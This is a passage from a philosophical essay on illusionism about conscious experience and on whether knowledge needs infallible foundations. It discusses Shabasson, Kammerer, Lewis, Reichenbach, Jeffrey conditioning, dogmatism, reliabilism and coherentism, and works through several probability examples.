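Illusionists still have to explain how people became so sure of something false, and Shabasson gives an unusually detailed explanation. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, their brain enters a certain physical state. Some process distinguishes this state from the one that grass produces and makes the result available, so the person judges, "I am having a red experience." Introspection reveals the result but not the neurons or the process.

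If the person doubts that the tomato is red, they can take it to the window, look again, and perhaps decide that it was orange all along. But nobody says, "It looks orange to me now, so it can't have looked red to me before." To check the earlier judgment about their experience, they would have to check the process that produced it, which they can't do by introspection. Shabasson suggests that people feel a judgment to be fallible if they have a way to check it and a tendency to do so. They have neither for judgments about their own experience, so those judgments feel infallible. In theory a brain scan could reveal a mistake, but he thinks that the feeling would persist even then, because it comes from a part of the brain that beliefs can't influence.

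He also suggests why we didn't evolve a way to check for such mistakes. They are probably rare, and a checking system would use resources and could itself go wrong, as the testing circuit in a computer can.

The feeling of infallibility then leads people to believe in phenomenal character, by reasoning they don't notice:

1. I can't be wrong that I am having a red experience.
2. If I am right, something must justify my judgment.
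3. So there is a quality, redness, that justifies it.

A brain state produced the judgment, but the person can't introspect that state, so they posit a quality in its place. They posit a different quality for green, because a single quality could not justify calling one experience red and the other green. Because they are unaware of having reasoned, they think they are directly acquainted with these qualities. Shabasson says they can't describe the qualities to a blind person because there is nothing to describe.

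The theory explains a lot from ordinary assumptions, but its first steps are doubtful. People can't check what they dreamed last night either, yet few feel infallible about their dreams. Step 2 depends on Shabasson's principle that anyone who believes something must also believe, at least tacitly, that they have a reason for it. This seems to demand too much of small children, as Sellars's condition on reports did. Shabasson calls both hypotheses speculative.

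In *The illusion of conscious experience*, François Kammerer thinks illusionists must explain why their view is hard even to contemplate, and not just hard to believe. He is extremely confident that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. By contrast, he can't clearly imagine that he seems to be having an experience of red but isn't having one. Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this difficulty the *illusion meta-problem*.

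Kammerer's solution is that people are born with a simple theory of knowledge, which they apply whenever they introspect. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, explains that for Kammerer, people automatically apply a built-in concept of *experience* to states that arise without their doing anything, such as seeing a colour when their eyes are open. According to the theory, these states have a special role in knowledge. This could explain why illusionism sounds absurd. If people think of experiences as the means by which anything appears to them, they will try to imagine an illusion of experience as one more experience, and so will fail to imagine it. The tradition of the given would then be a sophisticated version of this inborn theory. Psychologists could investigate whether people are born with it.

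The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The model is useful because it leaves out details, much as a bus map leaves out most streets. Someone who relied on it to describe their own mind would mention awareness but not neurons. This proposal is consistent with the finding that no part of a machine can represent the machine's whole state in full detail. Graziano rejects the label "illusionism" because he reserves the word "illusion" for rare malfunctions.

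Failing to perceive something is different from perceiving that it is absent. Armstrong used a stage trick to show how people might confuse the two. A woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The audience can't see her head, and it looks to them as if she has none. In the same way, people who can't introspect anything physical in their experience may conclude that it isn't physical.

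Kammerer (2019), in *How Rich is the Illusion of Consciousness?*, calls an illusion like the headless woman "sparse", because the audience draws a false conclusion from incomplete information. In a "rich" illusion, people have a false representation that persists after they learn the truth. The headless woman illusion stops working once the audience knows about the cloth, but toothaches still seem to hurt even to illusionists about consciousness. Shabasson reports that Kammerer therefore thinks theories like Graziano's and Dennett's can't explain how persistent the illusion of consciousness is. Shabasson says his own theory avoids the problem, since people can't stop making an inference they don't know they are making.

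None of these theories is well confirmed. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, concedes that illusionists can so far offer only "vague sketches" of how the illusion arises. Even a complete theory would explain only why people would find the given obvious if it did not exist, and people who really had given experiences might find them obvious for the same reasons.

### Can acquaintance rule illusionism out?

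The philosopher Matt Duncan argues that people know they are conscious because they are acquainted with their experiences. Acquaintance is not a belief, so a false belief can't undermine it. Nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist, so if a person is acquainted with the painfulness of a toothache, illusionism is false.

Beghetto objects that Duncan assumes experiences are just as they appear. Giustina's *primitive introspection*, the nonconceptual awareness of an experience, might support this assumption, since it is supposed to be direct and immune to error. Beghetto poses a dilemma about what "immune to error" means.

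- **Infallible in practice.** Errors never happen in the actual world, and its laws don't allow them, but they are not logically impossible. The introspecting and the experience must then be two separate things, since one could occur without the other. If so, there could be a gap between them, and illusionism is at least coherent.
- **Infallible in principle.** Errors are impossible in any circumstances. But then, Beghetto argues, there is no difference between getting an experience right and getting it wrong, so primitive introspection does not provide knowledge.

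The first half of the dilemma is fair. If errors are possible at all, realists can't dismiss illusionism as a contradiction, although it could still be false.

The second half is not convincing. Jackson pointed out that everyone who believes "I exist" is right, even though nobody can be wrong in believing it. People can also learn from primitive introspection even if it can't be done wrongly. Giustina gives the example of someone who has never tasted papaya and so doesn't know what it tastes like. That person is in a worse position than someone who has introspected the taste because they have never introspected it, not because they did so wrongly.

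A simpler objection works better. The claim that nobody can be acquainted with something unreal defines "acquaintance", much like the manufacturer's rule about thermometer readings. Illusionists can accept the definition and deny that anyone has ever been acquainted with phenomenal character. A person with toothache will insist that they are acquainted with the pain right now, but so would a zombie. If the person really is acquainted with it, they have evidence that the zombie lacks, and they are right to reject illusionism. But the definition will not persuade someone who doubts that they have this evidence.

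### From mistakes to illusion

People make many mistakes about their own minds, which might suggest that they could be wrong about having experiences at all. Frankish thinks that such mistakes lend illusionism some support. For example, people overestimate how much of a scene they see clearly, so they can be under a kind of illusion about their own experience.

Churchland's example shows very little about whether the givenness of experience is an illusion. Even if the spy is wrong to think that the ice cube hurts, he has only mistaken one feeling for another, and he still feels the cold. Such mistakes don't show that there are no feelings, just as birdwatchers' mistakes about species don't show that there are no birds. Kammerer, discussing a similar case, distinguishes this kind of error from an illusion in which everything appears to a person as if they were in pain, but they are not.

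Illusionism requires introspection to be fallible, because it holds that people are wrong about having experiences. But fallibility is compatible with every kind of realism, since physicalists and dualists can both say that people misjudge experiences they really have. An argument from fallibility to illusionism needs further premises, such as Bensinger's. The most doubtful of these is that the redness of red can't be reduced to anything physical. People believe this mainly because of how redness appears to them in introspection. Bensinger thinks that introspection misleads people about redness, so he can't use the fact that redness seems irreducible as evidence about the brain. He can use it only to describe what people believe in, much as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that ghosts would have to pass through walls. Physicalists who believe in experience will reply that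 introspection misleads people only about what redness would have to be, and not about whether it exists.

Maung suggests that illusionism also undermines its own evidence. Illusionists appeal to science, which depends on observation, and Maung takes observation to require conscious experience. If he is right, Bensinger's argument would give people reason to distrust the physics in premise 2. Bensinger can answer that observation requires only that instruments, eyes and brains respond reliably to what is there. A scientist whose brain registers that a pointer stands at 10.5 has the information she needs, whether or not seeing the pointer is like anything for her. This answer would not satisfy Descartes or Russell, who thought she had to begin from how the pointer looks.

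## Does knowledge need an infallible starting point?

C. I. Lewis would have said that the scientist reading the pointer needs more than reliable eyes. "If anything is to be probable," he wrote in 1946, "then something must be certain." Even the claim that the pointer *probably* stands at 10.5 needs support, in his view, because a thing is probable only in relation to some evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it needs evidence too. He thought this chain had to end in a certainty, such as how the pointer looks to her now.

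The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach argued with Lewis about this for more than twenty years. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) follow the dispute from a letter of 1930 to a symposium in December 1951. Lewis, Reichenbach and Nelson Goodman read papers at the symposium and published them the next year.

### Does the probability shrink to nothing?

Suppose that a statement q is 90% probable if A₁ is true, that A₁ is 90% probable if A₂ is true, and so on. Lewis multiplied these probabilities together. After ten steps the product is about 35%, and after fifty it is about half of one per cent. In an endless chain it shrinks to zero, so Lewis concluded that q has no probability unless the chain stops at a certainty.

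This calculation ignores the chance that q is true even though A₁ is false. With P(q | A₁) for the probability of q given A₁, the correct formula is:

P(q) = P(q | A₁)P(A₁) + P(q | ¬A₁)P(¬A₁)

Lewis included only the first of the two terms. Russell made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. But Lewis doubted that the second term would help, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless series could converge to anything but zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without giving a proof.

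Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof, and illustrate it with bacteria. Suppose that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability α = 0.9 if its mother had it and β = 0.3 if she didn't, and that the same is true of every earlier generation. Working backwards without end gives:

P(q) = β + β(α − β) + β(α − β)² + … = β / (1 − α + β)

With these figures the answer is 0.75, and distant ancestors hardly affect it. The probability is 0.752 if the ancestor ten generations back certainly had the trait, and 0.745 if she certainly lacked it.

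Lewis is right in the special case where β is 0. Then q could not be true without A₁, so the second term vanishes and the probability shrinks to zero. But Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability without certainty*, point out that this case is unusual. If q has some chance of being true whether or not A₁ is true, its probability is above zero.

So the argument from multiplication fails. But the calculation starts from the figures 0.9 and 0.3, and a biologist could learn those only by observing bacteria. Lewis's better argument was that logical relations between statements can't make any of them credible unless some are credible to begin with. Reichenbach had described knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space", which is similar to Neurath's ship. Lewis replied that unless some of the probabilities "can stand up alone", all of them will fall.

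Goodman answered that a statement needs some credibility of its own but doesn't have to be certain, and a person may still withdraw it later. Both he and Reichenbach stressed that judgments about experience have to be consistent with a person's other judgments. Suppose someone judges that a patch looks green, judges a moment later that it looks blue, and then judges that its look hasn't changed. They must withdraw one of the three judgments, and it could be the first.

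Lewis could blame the third judgment, which relies on memory, and insist that the first was certain when the person made it. Perhaps it was. But if the person can drop the first judgment a moment later, its certainty is as short-lived as that of Schlick's affirmations, and it's hard to see what that certainty adds to the credibility Goodman was already willing to grant.

### Cloth by candlelight

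The standard account of how to learn from evidence seems to be on Lewis's side. It is called *conditioning*. If a person learns E, the new probability of any other statement H should be its old probability given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this into two stages. First the probability of E rises to 1, without any inference, and then the person infers the new probabilities of everything else. The first stage is just what Lewis wanted, but once E has probability 1, it keeps that probability given any further evidence the person thinks possible, so no later conditioning can lower it. This is awkward because scientists sometimes take back their observations.

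The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that avoids this. In his example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but in that light it might be blue, or just possibly violet. The person also has a view about how likely the cloth is to sell the next day, depending on its colour.

| Colour | Probability before looking | Probability after looking | Chance of sale if it is this colour |
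|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possibilities whose probabilities the look has changed, Jeffrey's rule is:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E₁)P_new(E₁) + P_old(H | E₂)P_new(E₂) + …

Before the look, the probability of a sale was 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The person has learned something about the chance of a sale tomorrow without becoming certain of anything, and a second look by daylight can change the probabilities again. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one possibility gets probability 1.

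The rule works only if the look doesn't change the chance of sale for each colour, given in the last column of the table. If the candlelight also reveals a moth hole, the cloth will be harder to sell whatever its colour, and those chances no longer apply.

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey notes that some definitions of "Bayesian", the usual name for people who treat learning this way, would exclude him. *Probable knowledge* (reprinted in 2016) goes further than giving up certainty and proposes that belief, which comes in degrees, should take over the role that philosophers have given to knowledge.

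A follower of Lewis will say that the person *was* certain that the cloth looked like this. The 0.70 is then the person's earlier probability of green given that look, and ordinary conditioning is enough. Jeffrey thought there may be no statement, in English or in the person's own thoughts, that captures the look exactly. If some beliefs contain the experiences they are about, Lewis has a further problem. A person who can think of an exact look only while having it, as Mary can think of R only in front of the tomato, can't have decided beforehand how probable green would be given that look. They could have decided how probable green would be if the cloth looked *greenish*, but "it looks greenish" classifies the experience, and people can misclassify their experiences.

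Jeffrey showed how to do without certainty, but not where the 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 should come from. Suppose a merchant who badly wants violet cloth takes the same look and assigns 0.05 to green, 0.05 to blue and 0.90 to violet. He applies the rule correctly and concludes that he will probably make a sale (0.76). His mistake was in how he responded to what he saw, and applying the formula doesn't correct it, because the formula includes only his response.

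Jonathan Weisberg raised a related problem in 2009. A sock looks red, so a person raises the probability that it is red. Beforehand, they considered the colour of the lamp irrelevant to the colour of the sock. If they treat the look as evidence about the sock alone, Jeffrey's rule keeps the lamp irrelevant. Learning that the lamp was red then leaves them just as confident that the sock is red, when it should make them less confident. Huber's *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* denies that this is a problem for the rule. One solution is to treat the look as evidence about the sock and the lamp together, since it mainly counts against a sock of another colour under an ordinary lamp. That gives the right answer, but the person has to know which statements an experience bears on before they can use the rule.

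### Taking things as they seem

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives physicists' belief in Newtonian physics in the late 1700s as an example of a justified but false belief. *Modest foundationalists* think that foundational beliefs can also be justified but false. Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, the view that seemings justify beliefs, is one version of modest foundationalism. Pryor defends a similar view about perception, called *dogmatism*. On this view, if a piece of cloth looks green to someone who has no reason for doubt, that gives them some justification for believing that it is green.

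Neither view requires the person to notice that the cloth looks green to them. Both depart sharply from Descartes and Russell, because the foundation now consists of beliefs about cloth instead of beliefs about how cloth looks. This also deals with the merchant's case, at least roughly, since the cloth seemed green to him but he believed something else.

But why should a seeming provide any justification when merely believing something surely doesn't? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who finds themselves believing, for no reason, that the number of grains of sand on a beach is even. Huemer and Pryor think a seeming differs from a stray belief in what it is like to have one, because a seeming presents its content as true. Some of their critics find this obscure.

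A more specific worry is that what people expect or fear can shape how things seem to them. Jill is afraid that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his face look angry, and so she believes that he is. On Huemer's view, she now has a reason to believe it, even though she started with only a fear.

Huemer accepts this, because Jill can't tell where the seeming came from. Others say that her belief is justified but that something else is wrong with her, such as irresponsibility, or that her justification is not the kind that could give her knowledge. Huemer's answer is consistent and fair to Jill, who isn't being foolish. But the others concede to reliabilists that the history of a seeming matters even if the person knows nothing about it.

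A milder version of the problem has a better reply. Suppose a man has good reason to believe his car is in the garage, and when he glances in, this expectation makes him seem to see it there. He appears to gain extra support for his belief without any new information about the car. Tucker compares him to someone who hears from Bill, and then from Jill, that there is free pizza outside. Jill's report gives the listener a further reason to believe it, even if she only heard it from Bill, as long as the listener doesn't know that.

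### Knowledge that comes too easily

Stewart Cohen described another difficulty in 2002. A shopper wants a red table and sees one that looks red. If dogmatism is right, she can reason like this:

1. This table is red.
2. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lights.
3. So it is not a white table under red lights.

The look of the table justifies step 1, and step 2 is obvious. But she can't rule out trick lighting just by looking at the table, because the table would look the same under trick lighting.

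Suppose that before looking, she gives a 30% chance to a red table in ordinary light and a 1% chance to a white table under red lights, and that in every other case the table won't look red. When it does look red, only those two possibilities remain, and the chance of a white table under red lights rises from 1% to 1 in 31, or about 3%. The look of the table has made step 3 slightly *less* probable, so it can hardly justify that step.

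Pryor and others reply that such reasoning is useless against someone who suspects a trick, but can still justify the conclusion for someone who doesn't. That is hard to square with the figures, since her evidence counts against the conclusion whether or not she suspects anything. A better reply is that she was already justified in dismissing the trick, because shops rarely light their tables in red. That works for shops, but she has no such experience to draw on when the trick is a dream or a demon, so dogmatists would have to say that people may dismiss those possibilities without evidence. Perhaps they may, but then the way things seem is not all that justifies their beliefs.

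Some philosophers think that traditional foundationalists face the same problem, since a person directly aware of a pain could conclude "so this is not an itch that I am mistaking for a pain". Fumerton doesn't find this inference suspicious. If the person really is acquainted with the pain, the conclusion looks justified. He thinks the problem with his kind of theory is that it makes justification too hard to get.

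### Reliability without an inkling

According to Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually produces true beliefs, provided the person has no good reason to distrust it. It is foundational if the process didn't start from other beliefs. If a mind recorded its own states as reliably as a computer that goes wrong three times in 10,000, its beliefs about those states would easily qualify as justified.

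Reliabilists can also explain what the merchant and Jill did wrong. A probability of 0.70 for green is about right if cloth that looks that way to people by candlelight is green about 70% of the time. Jill's fears are a poor guide to Jack's moods, so her belief is unjustified.

BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no idea that he is. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, though he has no evidence for or against this. His clairvoyance produced the belief, so it is very likely true, but he has no more reason to trust it than he would a hunch, and most people judge that he shouldn't hold it. Lehrer's case of Mr Truetemp is similar. Unknown to him, a chip in his head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he believes that it is exactly 47 degrees.

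Goldman replied that Norman does have grounds for distrust, but one can easily change the story to remove them. Jack Lyons has a more interesting reply. He imagines a species of aliens who have evolved organs for clairvoyance, and thinks one of these aliens could be justified in believing that the President is in New York without knowing anything about the organ. On this view, Truetemp bothers people because a chip isn't one of his senses.

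Lyons may be right about the aliens, and his reply fits small children, who know that their knees hurt but have no views about their own reliability. The child has a pain to go on and Norman has nothing, but Norman's belief would seem just as odd if a peculiar itch reliably indicated where the President was and he didn't know that it was reliable. So the child must have more than a sensation that happens to be a good sign of something. But if we require Norman to have a justified belief about his reliability, we face Bergmann's regress again. An objector therefore needs something weaker than a belief, and will probably end up appealing to acquaintance.

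Descartes's demon raises a different problem for reliabilists. Imagine someone whose inner life is exactly like yours, but whom a demon deceives about everything else. Nearly all their beliefs are false, yet they seem as reasonable as you are, since they respond to the same experiences in the same way. Goldman suggested that they are justified only in the weak sense of being blameless. That seems to give them too little credit, because someone who reasons terribly through no fault of their own is also blameless, and a victim who reasons carefully is better justified than that person.

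Reliabilism also faces a problem of easy knowledge. A person could look at a series of objects, note each time that the object looks red and is red, and conclude that their colour vision is excellent. This is like testing a thermometer by comparing its readings with themselves. If reliable vision is enough to justify "it is red", it's not clear how a reliabilist can object to the test.

### Three bad witnesses

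Critics of coherentism usually object that beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world, as in Schlick's fairy story. Alvin Plantinga later imagined a climber whose beliefs suddenly stop changing while he is on a rock face. His friends get him down and take him to the opera. He still believes that he is on the mountain, and his beliefs fit together as well as they did when he was there.

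When BonJour was a coherentist, he answered that a system of beliefs about the world must include observations, meaning beliefs that come to a person without inference, and must treat many of them as likely to be true. A fairy story could agree with observations for a day, but if a system keeps agreeing with new ones for years, the best explanation is that it is roughly correct. The climber's beliefs fail this requirement at once, because they include no new observations.

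This is a good reply, but it makes coherentism look a lot like Goodman's view. Lewis himself had used the example of unreliable witnesses who agree. Suppose a car was one of ten colours, all equally likely, and each witness names the right colour only 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Three witnesses who haven't spoken to each other all say "green". The chance of all three saying this was 0.4³, or 0.064, if the car was green, and (0.6/9)³, or about 0.0003, if it was some other colour. The probability that the car was green is therefore 96%, although each witness is wrong more often than right.

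If the witnesses are guessing, and so are right 10% of the time, their agreement leaves the probability at 10%. Coherence can turn weak evidence into strong evidence only if the individual reports are better than guesses. So Lewis was right that some beliefs need credibility that doesn't come from fitting in with others. But they need surprisingly little of it, and nothing in the example is certain except, perhaps, what the witnesses said.

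### Is a fallible foundation only a pause?

An infallibilist will object to that "perhaps". The figure of 96% is calculated on the assumption that all three witnesses said "green". If the detective is only 90% sure of what she heard, the infallibilist will ask what evidence makes it 90%. McGrew holds that foundations have to be infallible, and the argument for this is close to Lewis's. A belief that might be false is at best probable, and a belief can be probable only given something. If that something is another belief that might be false, the regress continues and the first belief was not a foundation. If it is nothing at all, calling the belief "probable" is meaningless.

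This argument is serious, and "initial credibility" can sound like a name for the lack of an answer. But a third possibility is that the detective's experience of hearing the word, or the reliability of her hearing, makes her belief probable. Neither is a belief, so neither needs to be probable in turn. The infallibilist will raise the Sellarsian dilemma, but reliabilists deny that an experience must have content that is true or false in order to support a belief, and Huemer proposes his seemings as a way to avoid the dilemma.

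McGrew's answer to the dilemma gives the detective only "I am experiencing this". To conclude anything about the car, she must recognise the sound as the word "green", and she could be wrong about that. By McGrew's own standard, her recognition must then be probable given something certain. He could reply that she is certain that the sound now seems to match what she remembers. But apparent memories support a conclusion only if they are usually right, and she can't learn that from her present experience. She would have to know it independently of experience, and few philosophers think that anyone knows such things; Russell, unlike McGrew, admitted that he was relying on instinct.

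Jill can always ask whether her fears are affecting what she sees this time. An infallible belief would have the advantage of leaving no such question open, but only if she knew that the belief was infallible. Nancy, staring at her two-toned square, was no better placed than Jill to know that she had such a belief.
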